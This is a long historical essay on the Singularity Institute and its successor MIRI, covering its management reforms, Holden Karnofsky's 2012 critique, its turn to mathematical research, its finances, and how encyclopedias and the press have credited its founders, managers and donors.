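Muehlhauser gave Amy Willey Labenz a good deal of credit for improvements made before he became director. She built a working board, which met monthly from February 2010, and started monthly financial reports that December. She also played a major part in canceling programs that achieved too little for their cost.

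Muehlhauser was less fair to Tyler Emerson. Emerson's bulletin of May 2004 listed gifts by donor and amount, so the institute must have had some kind of donor records then, but Muehlhauser wrote as if it had gone eleven years without these basic practices. Either the institute later stopped keeping such records or nobody told Muehlhauser about them, which would not be surprising because it had just replaced most of its managers.

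In late 2011 the institute opened an account with a Google program that gives nonprofits $10,000 a month in free advertising. Helm wrote that he and Kevin Fischer adjusted the account for several months until they used the full allowance. The full allowance was nominally worth $120,000 a year, about an eighth of the institute's spending in 2011, though free advertising is less useful than cash. Fischer later served as an unpaid director and treasurer.

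Malo Bourgon, another member of Muehlhauser's staff, stayed much longer. He was chief operating officer and treasurer by 2016 and became chief executive in 2023. His part in the changes before 2015 is harder to separate from Muehlhauser's, because Muehlhauser wrote the public accounts of them.

### Was money the problem?

Yudkowsky responded to the comparison by saying that these improvements could not have happened on earlier budgets. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, although Yudkowsky sat on the board that employed him. Muehlhauser pointed out that a donor database, work logs and staff dinners cost very little. Other improvements cost less than the institute had spent on Ben Goertzel's AI research or on renting apartments in Berkeley for visiting fellows.

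Muehlhauser had no management experience. He read what experts recommended, consulted people who had solved the same problem, and did what they said. Many of his fixes came from *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. When he phoned the institute's advisors, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He concluded that "a gap in general rationality" had held back the institute, whose members taught rationality. He also admitted that as an intern he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate.

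His explanation seems too simple. According to another LessWrong reader, Yudkowsky said he had read that same manual in 2000, while he was founding the institute. Someone familiar with the fellows program remembered Anna Salamon reading beginners' books on management and productivity and trying to apply them. So people at the institute had looked for advice, at least sometimes, but they may have lacked someone who wanted to spend his days carrying it out.

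Other comments on Holden Karnofsky's critical post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which had prompted Muehlhauser's comparison, support this view. One reader who had worked with several charities, including Wikimedia organizations, thought the institute was fairly normal. He had often seen charities take years to change from a band of enthusiasts into a professional staff. Another person had offered to help with the organization directly but was told that they were "too competent" and should start another business instead, which suggests that the institute was not looking very hard for managers.

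Yudkowsky then explained that he had not meant to blame everything on a lack of money. He had known he could not run the organization himself and had hoped others could while he worked on Friendly AI or wrote the Sequences, but they had not succeeded either. He said the institute had survived because it had enough money to take risks, such as paying Muehlhauser to stay on before anyone knew he would become director.

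Yudkowsky's admission is strong evidence about who did *not* build the organization, since he had nothing to gain by making it. It is weaker evidence against the managers before Muehlhauser, whom he did not name. Emerson had started a conference and helped bring in the institute's richest donor, achievements that a list of missing databases leaves out. Yudkowsky's explanation also increases the donors' share of the credit, because they kept a badly run charity going until it found a better manager.

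The board deserves some credit too. One commenter said that very few established organizations would have given so much power to an untrained intern with almost no outside reputation.

### Karnofsky's case against the organization

Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. GiveWell supported that decision, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments, three of which were about the institute's theory of AI risk.

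Karnofsky's first objection was that even a carefully designed Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design, because nobody could have tested the theory before relying on it completely. He also thought the institute had overlooked "tool" AI, a program that works out the best option and displays it without acting on it, as Google Maps does with routes. Finally, he expected AI to develop in ways that would make the work then being done on Friendly AI irrelevant.

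If Karnofsky was right about these points, even an excellently managed institute would have been a poor choice for donors. He also had separate objections to the organization itself, which he said would make him extremely wary of giving even if he accepted the whole theory.

Part of that case was that the institute had failed to persuade people. It wanted to make them aware of the risks of AI, yet after years of writing it had no clear answer to Karnofsky's three basic objections and few impressive endorsements. People had pointed him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but after watching them speak, he thought both disagreed with the institute's specific views. In a 2007 interview with *Reason*, Thiel said he wanted free countries to develop technology faster, which suggests that Karnofsky was right about him.

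Jaan Tallinn was a better example. According to interview notes held by Open Philanthropy, the institute's staff told GiveWell in February 2011 that Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to their ideas. He found none and became a donor. Karnofsky knew Tallinn's views well, having debated AI with him in 2011, but left him out of his discussion of endorsements. One convinced donor would have weakened the complaint without fully answering it.

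Karnofsky also thought the institute avoided tests it might fail. He welcomed the strategic plan and the monthly reports, but the measures he found in them were either basic, such as designing a website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. The staff and their supporters seemed to him to believe they were unusually rational. He had enjoyed the Sequences, but compared them to good essays about basketball, which do not show that the writer can play.

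His next complaint was the most relevant to what the institute did afterwards. The institute said it wanted to build Friendly AI or develop the theory for it, but its core staff seemed to spend most of their time on other activities, such as LessWrong posts and rationality training. Yudkowsky was writing books for a popular audience. Karnofsky did not think this work advanced the theory or reached the people most likely to build AI.

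Karnofsky's last criticism concerned the 2009 theft. He thought such a large loss in such a small organization was a major failure of hiring or financial controls, and that the institute still had not explained it properly.

He advised donors who cared about human extinction to wait for a better organization and meanwhile put their money into a donor-advised fund, which holds gifts until the donor recommends a charity. But he had a generally good impression of Muehlhauser and Helm, and said he would not be surprised if the institute improved.

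### What the institute conceded

Muehlhauser had seen a draft of the post before it appeared and agreed with much of it. He thought Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially those about "past organizational competence", or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this response significantly in the institute's favor.

Muehlhauser gave his full answer in July, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, and said it lacked the money and people to write clear ones. He accepted that it generally lacked impressive endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it had not tried very hard to get them. He admitted that its leaders had often overestimated their own rationality and had been "pretty irrational about organizational development at many times". But he disputed Karnofsky's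 test of rationality, because psychologists had found that rationality predicts success only weakly.

Muehlhauser said that the institute had won judgments for the full amount stolen and had so far recovered several thousand dollars. At least three staff members and a treasurer from outside the staff and board now checked the accounts regularly. Muehlhauser blamed two former employees for the theft, whereas an earlier account mentions only one former contractor, and he did not explain the difference.

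Muehlhauser defended how the institute had spent its time. He argued that a team to work on Friendly AI would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. The institute had lacked both, so it had first built a movement through LessWrong, the Harry Potter story and the Summit. The defense is reasonable, but it makes the early years sound more deliberate than they were, since the founders had meant to leave movement-building to others.

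Yudkowsky wrote a separate reply about tool AI, which Muehlhauser summarized. Yudkowsky argued that somebody has to understand what a program's mathematics will do in the real world, whether the program acts or only gives advice, so the institute's experts would be needed either way. He also thought tool AI had its own hidden dangers. He answered the complaint that the institute had never addressed the idea by saying that many prominent people each had a different "obvious" solution to Friendly AI, and that hardly anyone had proposed Karnofsky's.

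Karnofsky was not persuaded. In September 2012 he wrote that the broader a charity's mission, the more impressive its team had to be, because donors have fewer specific results to judge it by. Muehlhauser had defended the institute by describing its mission broadly, which in Karnofsky's view raised the standard it had to meet. Karnofsky had enjoyed the Sequences, the Harry Potter story and the Summit, but did not think they were enough. He also wanted to compare the institute with all charities that ask for donations, not only those working on AI risk.

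Looking back on the dispute, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met argued that a tiny chance of success was enough when so much was at stake, an argument he had already resisted in 2010. For some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them. The institute's leaders did not use the argument themselves, and Muehlhauser had written in his reply that they thought the probability of a large impact was "not tiny".

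### The conversion, step by step

The conversion had begun before Karnofsky's post. In his December 2011 video, Muehlhauser said the institute planned to move most of its rationality work to a separate organization, so that people could support either cause without the other. Karnofsky may later have made the separation seem more urgent.

The Center for Applied Rationality split off from the institute in 2012 to teach people how to reason better. Yudkowsky had been planning it with a few others and meant to return to AI full-time once that was done. The institute gave the center substantial support at the start. Muehlhauser saw the split as more than a way to remove a distraction, since one reason he gave for helping to launch the center was that the institute's staff needed to improve their own rationality.

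The institute began holding research workshops in November 2012. Muehlhauser had described the idea a year earlier, using as his model the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Tim Gowers posted a hard unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. After 37 days and 800 comments from 27 people, Gowers was confident that they had solved it. The institute's supporters had already worked on decision theory in a similar way, through blog posts, a workshop and a mailing list. Muehlhauser thought research would go even faster if talented people worked in the same building.

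He wanted them to solve problems more precise than "make AI friendly". One was how a program should make decisions if it can rewrite its own code, including the part that makes the decisions. Another was how it can keep the same goals when it learns that the world is made of different things than it had supposed. A third was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs, but a real computer may not have time to check whether a mathematical statement is true, so it needs a sensible way to assign the statement a probability in the meantime.

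The institute gave up the Summit in December 2012, a month after the first of these workshops. In the newsletter, the institute called this the biggest shift in its operations since 2006.

The institute had also lost its old name in the sale, and on 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name that described a subject of study instead of a prediction. It had good reasons to change its name anyway. In July 2012 Muehlhauser had complained that many people thought the institute's mission depended on a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to superhuman AI, and had admitted that the name Singularity Institute encouraged this.

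When the institute announced in April 2013 that it would turn from outreach to mathematics, it was therefore mostly confirming a change it had already made. It still lacked a full-time research staff. Over the next few years it hired people such as Benya Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Scott Garrabrant to work on the problems studied at the workshops.

Muehlhauser did not do this mathematics himself, but he did more for research than manage it. He wrote introductions to AI risk for newcomers and directed a dozen papers, with remote collaborators putting in most of the hours. He also contracted the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain the institute's main result in decision theory in terms that academics would accept. A biography from his time as director, the Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, describes him as working on several research papers.

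### Does "conversion" fit the numbers?

The table gives figures, in thousands of dollars, that ProPublica extracted from the tax returns. Program income presumably came mostly from the Summit until 2012. Pay covers executives and other staff.

| Year | Revenue | Program income | Spending | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 915 | 159 | 645 | 201 |
| 2011 | 946 | 282 | 956 | 321 |
| 2012 | 1,634 | 295 | 1,314 | 428 |
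| 2013 | 1,722 | 1 | 702 | 301 |
| 2014 | 1,128 | 7 | 948 | 438 |
| 2015 | 1,659 | 22 | 1,653 | 629 |
| 2016 | 2,359 | 13 | 1,765 | 945 |

In 2013 the institute's program income almost disappeared and its spending fell by nearly half, so it had clearly stopped doing one kind of work. Pay also fell, by 30%, so the institute did not immediately replace its event organizers with mathematicians. It paid for more research only after cutting other work. Pay for staff other than executives rose from $80,000 in 2013 to $431,000 in 2015, when total spending first passed its 2012 level.

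The institute also became much more financially secure. At the end of 2011 its net assets would have covered about five months of spending at that year's rate, compared with two and a half years of spending two years later. The cuts helped, as did donations, which rose from $664,000 in 2011 to $1.33 million in 2013.

Part of the money came from selling assets, which brought in $332,000 in 2012 and $366,000 in 2013. The institute had reported no such income in the previous two years, so these sums may include payments for the Summit and the old name. They could also include gains on donated assets. The full returns should show what it sold.

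Even with this money, the institute began its conversion with much less than Muehlhauser had said it would need. In July 2012 he had estimated that a Friendly AI team would cost at least a few million dollars a year, but donations did not reach $2 million until 2016, the year after he left. He may have overestimated the cost, but it is more likely that the institute began with a smaller team than he wanted, since it was still short of researchers in 2016.

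In that year Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky directed, considered giving the institute $1.5 million a year, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. Soares said that a budget of $3–4 million would pay for nine core researchers. If these figures refer to the same kind of job, the institute had only about three to five core researchers three years after its conversion. In early 2011 it had also supported about five people who did some research, but they also worked on popular books, outreach and other tasks, so the conversion changed the researchers' work more than their number.

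Papers are harder to compare. In 2009 the institute listed five, mostly on ethics and the social consequences of AI. In 2016 it sent Open Philanthropy five results that it had chosen as particularly noteworthy from the previous eighteen months, and all five were technical.

Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisors and eight outside academics to help it judge this work. They generally thought it was nontrivial but unimpressive. An exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on programs that reason about programs like themselves. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

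That assessment is harsh, but it did not cover all of the institute's work. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, and one of the five results was not yet written up. The institute had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. That may have been true, but the prediction also gave the institute a way to discount a negative review.

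The people in charge of the review knew the institute and were not hostile to it. Nick Beckstead, who led the review, had worked with Muehlhauser on the outline of a paper about AI risk, and Daniel Dewey, who spent about 100 hours studying the research, had been a research associate of the institute. "Conversion" is therefore a fair description of the change in what the institute worked on after 2012, but when Muehlhauser left, people still disagreed about whether it had become a good research institute.

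### After Muehlhauser

Soares became executive director at the start of June 2015. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 in 2016 despite doubts about its research. It thought its assessment might be wrong, and it wanted to recognize the institute's early work explaining how hard it is to give an AI the right goals. The grant was based on the judgment of three people, including Karnofsky, who had advised donors four years earlier not to give to the institute. According to Timelines, Open Philanthropy then gave $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020.

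Cryptocurrency made some of the institute's supporters rich. Timelines reports a surge of gifts from these supporters in 2017 and more in 2021, including some from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Donations reached $25.8 million in 2021, about 39 times the 2011 total. In 2023 Bourgon became chief executive and Soares became president. In 2024 the institute started a team to work on government policy toward AI, so its conversion to mathematics was not permanent.

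In 2024, the latest year for which ProPublica lists a tax return, the institute received $596,000 in donations, less than in 2010, and spent $6.5 million, about ten times as much as in 2010. It still had $15.2 million in net assets, mostly from gifts made in 2021. The return lists eleven people the institute paid directly, though it doesn't have to list all staff. Yudkowsky, by then chair of the board as well as head researcher, earned $599,970, and Bourgon earned $241,531. Edwin Evans, a donor since 2004, was still an unpaid board member.

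## How encyclopedias, the press and the institute have named the founders

Wikipedia's account of the founding has changed at least twice. The 1 November 2005 copy of *Yudkowsky* names Eliezer Yudkowsky and "internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins" as the founders. They met on the Extropians list, where both had been active for several years, and started the institute after long discussions about the risks and opportunities of smarter-than-human intelligence. Both accepted the controversial claim that within a few decades people could build an AI capable of improving its own design. On this account, Atkins helped come up with the idea for the institute as well as set it up.

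The 2005 copy of the article omits Sabine Atkins. It linked to the articles of incorporation, the legal document that created the institute, so its editors could have checked. But Timelines notes that she was still Sabine Stoeckel when the institute began, so anyone looking through the papers for a second Atkins might not have found one. Or the editors may have known the founding as a story about two men on a mailing list.

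According to the article, the institute's funding doubled every year up to 2002, its best year so far. The editors also left out that the Atkinses had been paying for Yudkowsky's fellowship and that they stopped near the end of 2002.

The article gives more attention to the people who ran the institute. It first names Tyler Emerson, the executive director, then Michael Anissimov, then Yudkowsky. It also lists Christian Rovner as volunteer coordinator and credits Michael Roy Ames with the Canadian branch.

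By April 2011, the copy called *Singularity Institute* listed the founders as Yudkowsky and "Internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins". The founders are correct, but the evidence that Sabine was an entrepreneur is no better than the evidence that Brian was. The editors had cut the mailing list, the discussions and Brian's views on AI, so little remained about the couple beyond their names. The article still covered the move to California and the first Summits, but the editors had cut Emerson, who managed the institute at the time and had left two years earlier. Michael Vassar was now the president.

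The third wording, that Yudkowsky founded the institute "with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins", appears in a copy of Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* made no earlier than 27 August 2018. The article's opening sentence names him as the only founder, and he is the only person listed under "Key people". The article mentions only Yudkowsky's past on the Extropians list, although the 2005 version mentioned Brian's too.

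| Copy of the article | Founders | Funders named | Managers named | Sabine Atkins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins | None | Emerson, Anissimov, Rovner | Missing |
| April 2011 | Yudkowsky, Brian and Sabine Atkins | Peter Thiel | Vassar | Founder |
| August 2018 or later | Yudkowsky | The Atkinses; Thiel, for the Summit | None | Funder |

In 2005 Brian Atkins was described as a founder, with no mention of his money, but by the third copy he was described only as a donor. The third wording is wrong about the legal founding, since all three people incorporated the institute and the Atkinses sat on its board. It could be defended if "founded" means "had the idea", but readers can't tell that the word has that meaning here.

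### How two founders became funders

The new wording probably came from an October 2015 profile of MIRI by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technology. The profile names Yudkowsky as the institute's founder and "Internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins" as its initial funders. Wikipedia cites it in the first of three footnotes to the sentence about the founding. The profile also describes Yudkowsky as "largely self-educated", which became "mostly self-educated" in Wikipedia.

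The profile's description of the couple matches the 2011 Wikipedia article word for word. The profile's writer may have taken the description from Wikipedia and changed the verb. If so, Wikipedia's editors later replaced a correct statement with a less accurate paraphrase of it and cited the paraphrase as evidence. But both writers may have copied an older text, such as a page on the institute's website, so this circular sourcing is only a guess. The evidence that the later Wikipedia article drew on the profile is much stronger.

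An editor could have made this change while trying to improve the article, which since July 2010 had carried a banner with a request for more sources and a notice that editors might remove unsourced claims. To support the Atkinses' part, an editor would have wanted an independent publication, because Wikipedia generally prefers those to an organization's statements about itself. The 2015 profile was independent in that sense, but it was worse evidence of who had incorporated the institute than the institute's own early website.

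The date of the change is uncertain. If the profile was the source, the change came after October 2015. Another footnote to the same sentence, for a *Financial Times* article, has an access date of 27 August 2018, and several others date from that July. Somebody was therefore working on the Wikipedia article's sources that summer and may have rewritten the account of the founding then. Wikipedia keeps every version of its articles and a discussion page for each, so the exact edit, and possibly the reason for it, should be easy to find.

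The wording then spread to other sites, since Wikipedia allows anyone to reuse its text. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people and organizations, has a copy that omits the phrase about Yudkowsky's education but keeps the words about funding from the Atkinses. Because the text is copied, it does not independently confirm Wikipedia's statement.

### Reference works with one founder or three

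The entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists the founders alphabetically as Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The entry's editors cited "About SIAI", a page the institute published in 2000, for this list, whereas Wikipedia's editors relied on a profile written fifteen years later. The different sources probably explain most of the difference in wording.

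The EA Forum's editors kept all three founders' names, including the Atkinses', when they revised the entry in the summer of 2022. They put more work into the institute's recent funding, changing Open Philanthropy's total from "almost $15 million" to "over $14.7 million" and adding more than $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. The entry's funding figures begin with donors who gave long after the founding.

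Google's search summary panel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists only Yudkowsky as founder. The panel credits Wikipedia for its description of the institute, but the quoted part does not mention a founder, and the panel gives no other source for the listing. It does not mention the Atkinses, even as funders. This omission matters more than most because many people who look up the institute will read only the panel.

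Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists only Yudkowsky in its "Founded By" field. On 31 March 2026 an AI model, Haiku 4.5, compared the record with its source and rated it only partly correct, because the source also lists the Atkinses as co-founders. Such a field can usually hold more than one name, but a person in a hurry is likely to enter only the first and most familiar.

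*Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a mocking biography on the skeptical website RationalWiki, avoids this mistake by stating that he "cofounded" the institute. The writer did not name the other founders there, but a reader would know that there were others.

### What the institute tells visitors

The institute named three incorporators in 2000. On its current history page, MIRI credits the founding to Yudkowsky, "along with Brian and Sabine Atkins". The AI check of Longterm Wiki's record quotes that wording, so it was in use by March 2026. MIRI now names Yudkowsky first and the couple separately, but it still credits all three with founding the institute. The page does not mention that the Atkinses paid for anything.

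The rest of the page consistently names Yudkowsky when describing ideas and writing, and usually names the institute when describing organizational work. Yudkowsky realized that giving a smarter-than-human AI human values was a problem, and he wrote the essays that led to LessWrong. "MIRI" co-founded and organized the Singularity Summit and ran the research workshops. "MIRI leadership" became worried in 2017 that advanced AI might arrive soon, and pessimistic about its own research in 2020.

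The page names only four people in a history of about 25 years: Yudkowsky, the two Atkinses and Nate Soares, who appears as Yudkowsky's co-author on the September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It leaves out Emerson, Vassar, Luke Muehlhauser and Amy Willey Labenz, but also Thiel and every other donor, so the omissions are not limited to managers.

A page like this is understandable, since most visitors want to know what MIRI thinks about AI and a list of former executives would not help them. Yudkowsky also still works there and is its best-known author, while the Atkinses' last recorded role was as directors in 2002. But a historian who relied on the page would wrongly conclude that the Summit had no particular organizer.

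The page also gives Yudkowsky sole credit for noticing the problem, between 2000 and 2003. That is a better date than the one in Wikipedia's later article, which says the institute turned to the risks of AI only when it moved to California in 2005, four years after he published *Creating Friendly AI*. Neither account mentions Brian Atkins's letters of 2000 about the danger, which show that the founders shared the worry from the beginning. The letters do not make Atkins the author of the theory, since Yudkowsky did much more to identify an AI's goals as a technical problem.

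The Internet Archive has saved copies of the institute's website since 14 September 2000, according to Timelines. The saved "about" pages should show whether the institute always named all three founders or dropped the Atkinses for a time.

### The missing donors

MIRI's 2026 list of donors who have given at least $500,000 has twelve entries. It includes the Thiel Foundation and Edwin Evans but not the Atkinses.

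The simplest explanation is that they gave less than $500,000. Their estimated support for the fellowship was just under $70,000, about a seventh of the amount needed to qualify and roughly what the institute received per day in 2021.

The $500,000 list is incomplete, though. It omits three donors whom MIRI credits with more than that amount on a separate page for donors of $5,000 or more: the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($3,372,000), the Long-Term Future Fund ($788,994) and Blake Borgeson ($510,492). The Atkinses' absence from the list therefore does not prove that they gave less than $500,000, though other evidence makes it very likely.

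Their absence from the longer list is harder to explain, because even a single year of Yudkowsky's stipend was almost five times the $5,000 minimum. There are several possibilities:

- The Atkinses may have declined public recognition. MIRI also asks donors it has missed to get in touch, and they may never have done so.
- The institute may have lost the records during its years without a working donor database.
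- The institute may not have counted all of the couple's support as donations. Free housing is easy to leave out, and some of the money may have gone to Yudkowsky without passing through the general fund.

Faulty records are not a full explanation, since the institute credited some other early supporters, such as Jason Joachim and Ames, though both may have given again after the records improved. The list also seems to contain at least one clerical error. Kevin Fischer appears at $21,230 and Kevin R. Fischer at $5,000, but they may be the same man.

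The number of contributors rose from 4,813 to 4,872 between two copies of the page, while the table of names and sums kept the same date, 30 April 2026. Fewer than 200 of these contributors appear by name, so the couple's absence is not evidence that anyone set out to erase them. MIRI names the couple as founders on another page of the same website.

The ranking by size also changes over time. Thiel's foundation came before Jaan Tallinn in an earlier version of the $500,000 list, but it now comes after him because Tallinn's total of $1,631,447 is $4,447 higher. The list is based on gifts, so it leaves out contributions of time. Ames helped to run the institute's affairs in Canada, but he is on the list because he also gave money. Emerson, Vassar, Muehlhauser and Labenz are not on it.

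### Journalists and biographers

Writers who discuss the institute because of their interest in a famous donor tend to begin with him. *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's book about Sam Altman, for example, refers to "Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute." The possessive need not mean that Yudkowsky founded it alone, since people often refer to an institute by its best-known member. The Atkinses' recorded support had also ended before Thiel began to give, so a writer interested in him had little reason to mention them. Still, a reader who knows nothing else will probably assume that the institute was Yudkowsky's alone and that it depended on Thiel's money.

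The same phrase appears in an AI-generated abstract of an article by Hagey on Thiel and Yudkowsky. Hagey didn't write the abstract, so it doesn't show whom she credits in the full article. Some readers will see only the abstract, which mentions Yudkowsky and Thiel but none of the institute's other founders or managers.

The Future of Life Institute's profile gives the Atkinses more credit than either of these, because it records that the institute had a funder before Thiel. But the profile is probably also why Wikipedia does not list them as founders.

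The table contains eight short descriptions of the institute from reference works, the press, a think tank and MIRI. They are a convenience sample, chosen because each is available or quoted online and mentions the institute's origins or funding. The table covers only the passages discussed here, so a dash means that the passage names nobody in that role.

| Description | Founder | Funder | Manager |
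|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Yudkowsky | Brian and Sabine Atkins | – |
| *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (RationalWiki) | Yudkowsky, as a co-founder | – | – |
| EA Forum, 2022 | Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins, Yudkowsky | Later grant-makers | – |
| Google | Yudkowsky | – | – |
| Hagey's book, 2025 | None stated, but "Yudkowsky's" institute | Thiel | – |
| Longterm Wiki, 2026 | Yudkowsky | – | – |
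| MIRI, 2026 | Yudkowsky, Brian and Sabine Atkins | – | – |
| Institute for Security and Technology | – | – | Malo Bourgon |

The sample is much too small to show how often books and newspapers credit each person, and some rows may depend on the same source. The two descriptions that accurately name all three founders are the institute's own and the one whose editors cited the institute's page from 2000.

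Bourgon, the only manager in the table, appears there because the last description is his own biography. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Malo Bourgon* credits him with helping to set up many of MIRI's "core systems, processes, and program activities". He joined in 2012 as a program management analyst, having recently completed a master's degree in engineering. The biography dates the founding to 2000 but does not name a founder.

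Other managers also received credit while in office, such as Emerson in the 2005 Wikipedia article and Vassar in the 2011 version. By the third copy, the editors had removed Vassar but had not replaced him with Muehlhauser or Soares.

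## Arguments about how much credit organizational work deserves

Most short accounts of the institute name Yudkowsky and leave out its managers. Someone who knew the whole history could still defend that choice, because the funders and managers were supporting his ideas and writing. Other people would argue that the institute was a joint product, or that its managers did their jobs too badly to deserve much credit.

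### The case for the founder

The first argument for crediting Yudkowsky is that early donors were paying for his research, and the institute was the means of getting the money to him. The Atkinses mainly paid for his fellowship, and the 2004 appeal was entirely for his salary. In *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) told donors that Yudkowsky's theory of Friendly AI was "the cornerstone of our AI project" and that the project could not responsibly begin until the theory was far enough along.

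Yudkowsky's writing also brought in later donors. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), 21 of the larger donors of 2013 had found the institute through his posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, in addition to the four who had found it through his Harry Potter story. About 35 donors answered MIRI's survey, so about 70% of them had found the institute through his writing.

MIRI also reported great difficulty winning donors who had not already spent time with ideas such as applied rationality, effective altruism or the risks of AI. It planned to send most new contacts to the communities that discussed these ideas, including one of the main ones, which Yudkowsky had started, and to ask for money only afterward.

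An anonymous donor quoted in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014) had looked through the institute's blog and papers before giving, but called this "largely sanity-checking". LessWrong had already persuaded the donor. MIRI chose which story to publish, so this one may not be typical, though it is consistent with the survey.

MIRI's figures, however, are about how donors first heard of the institute, which is not the same as why they gave. About half of those who answered also said they were excited about the new technical research and its results, and Muehlhauser had done much to organize that research. The anonymous donor credited "my interactions on LessWrong", and many people besides Yudkowsky wrote there.

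The survey also counted donors rather than dollars. In the year to February 2014 MIRI raised about $1.66 million, and more than half came from three people. Jed McCaleb, a programmer, gave $525,000 worth of XRP, a cryptocurrency he had helped create. Thiel gave $250,000 and Tallinn $100,000. MIRI did not publish individual answers, so it is unclear whether any of the three was among the 25. Thiel, at least, began giving before either blog existed.

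The most important reply is that Yudkowsky's popular writing came too late to explain how the institute survived its first six years. Overcoming Bias began in 2006 and the Harry Potter story in 2010. The institute was already paying Yudkowsky a salary when he was writing the Sequences, so earlier donors helped fund those essays and should share the credit for some of the money the essays later attracted.

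### The institute as a joint product

One argument for seeing the institute as a joint product is that it depended on people other than Yudkowsky. He would probably have had no full-time salary in 2000 without the Atkinses, and there might have been no Summit without Emerson. Vassar and Salamon filled a house with visiting fellows, and Muehlhauser turned the institute toward research workshops. None of them produced the theory of Friendly AI, but Yudkowsky admitted that he could not run the organization himself.

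The later research program needed even more organizing. By April 2014 MIRI had three full-time researchers working on Friendly AI, about 25 former workshop participants who had performed well and wanted to come back, and about 40 applicants it considered promising. Somebody had to find, judge and invite these people, and pay for the workshops. MIRI wanted to raise $1.7 million over the following year but thought it might well fall short, and Muehlhauser expected to spend more of his time on fundraising.

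This shows that Yudkowsky did not build the institute alone, but not how much credit the others deserve. The institute also needed a bank, but nobody credits the bank, because another one would have done just as well. A funder or manager deserves a large share of the credit only if they were hard to replace or unusually good at the job.

### A weak decade

Critics of the managers can take much of their evidence from the institute's own staff. Muehlhauser found that the institute had lacked basic records and supervision, and a contractor had stolen nearly a fifth of a year's receipts. Karnofsky thought the organization itself was a reason not to donate, even for someone who accepted its theory.

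MIRI's review of 2013 adds to the case. Apart from Google's free advertising, the institute didn't apply for grants until late that year, and by April 2014 it had received none. Yudkowsky had soured on foundations by 2002, but managers who wanted steadier income could have tested his opinion long before 2013. Even in 2014, staff had to spend a lot of time filling gaps in the donor database before they could write the review.

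On this view, the managers of the first decade deserve little credit for the institute's survival, because Yudkowsky's writing and a few patient donors kept it going. Better managers might have hired a research team years earlier.

This criticism is partly right, but it sets a high standard for a charity that took in about $9,000 in two months in the spring of 2004. It also leaves out the Summit and Emerson's successful fundraising.

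Critics who give managers less credit because of poor results should also give researchers less. Karnofsky complained both that the institute was badly run and that it had developed little of the theory it promised. The board responsible for the managers included Yudkowsky, so he shares the blame if it left weak managers in charge.

The criticism also assumes that good management would have made a large difference. A comment on a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2013) offers some evidence for this. A donor who had just mailed a check for $10,000 wrote of being "much happier" with the institute as an organization than ever before. One comment proves little, but if better management encourages gifts of that size, Muehlhauser and his staff deserve real credit for it, even if their predecessors do not.

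### Why famous people get more credit

The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar problem in science in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), drawing on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit for joint work and little-known ones too little. A chemist said that people who saw his name on a paper tended to remember it and forget the others. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's gospel about giving more to those who already have. He thought the laureates were good witnesses because they were describing an unfairness that benefited them.

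Merton also saw a use for the effect, since a famous name gets a paper noticed. One laureate said that if he left his name off a student's paper, perhaps nobody would read it, but if he put it on, the student would not get enough credit. Similarly, building an appeal around Yudkowsky was probably the best way for Emerson to raise the money, but it also made Emerson less visible.

Merton later added, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), that unequal credit is evidence of the effect only if the contributions were the same or nearly so. His examples include two papers that the geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby wrote together and published in the same issue of a journal. Other scientists had cited the one with Lewontin as senior author about 525 times and the one with Hubby about 310. Lewontin was better known to the readers. The comparison is imperfect, because Hubby's paper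 described a method and Lewontin's applied it, and readers may have found the results more useful.

The condition that contributions be equal holds for only part of the institute's history. An account that calls only Yudkowsky a founder, when three people incorporated the institute, fits Merton's pattern well. So does the neglect of Robert Zahra, who gave almost exactly as much as Thiel in 2007. But writing a theory and running a conference are different kinds of work and may not have been equal contributions, so Yudkowsky's greater fame does not show that he got too much credit compared with Emerson.

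Another example in Merton's second paper fits the managers better. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane thought his student S. K. Roy deserved about 95% of the credit for some experiments on rice. But Roy had no doctorate, and Haldane expected people to conclude either that the research was no good or that Haldane had done it. The institute's managers can lose credit in both ways, because people may think that their work was poor or that the institute was really Yudkowsky's. Merton admitted that he had made a similar mistake in 1968, when he used so much of Zuckerman's material that she should have been his co-author.

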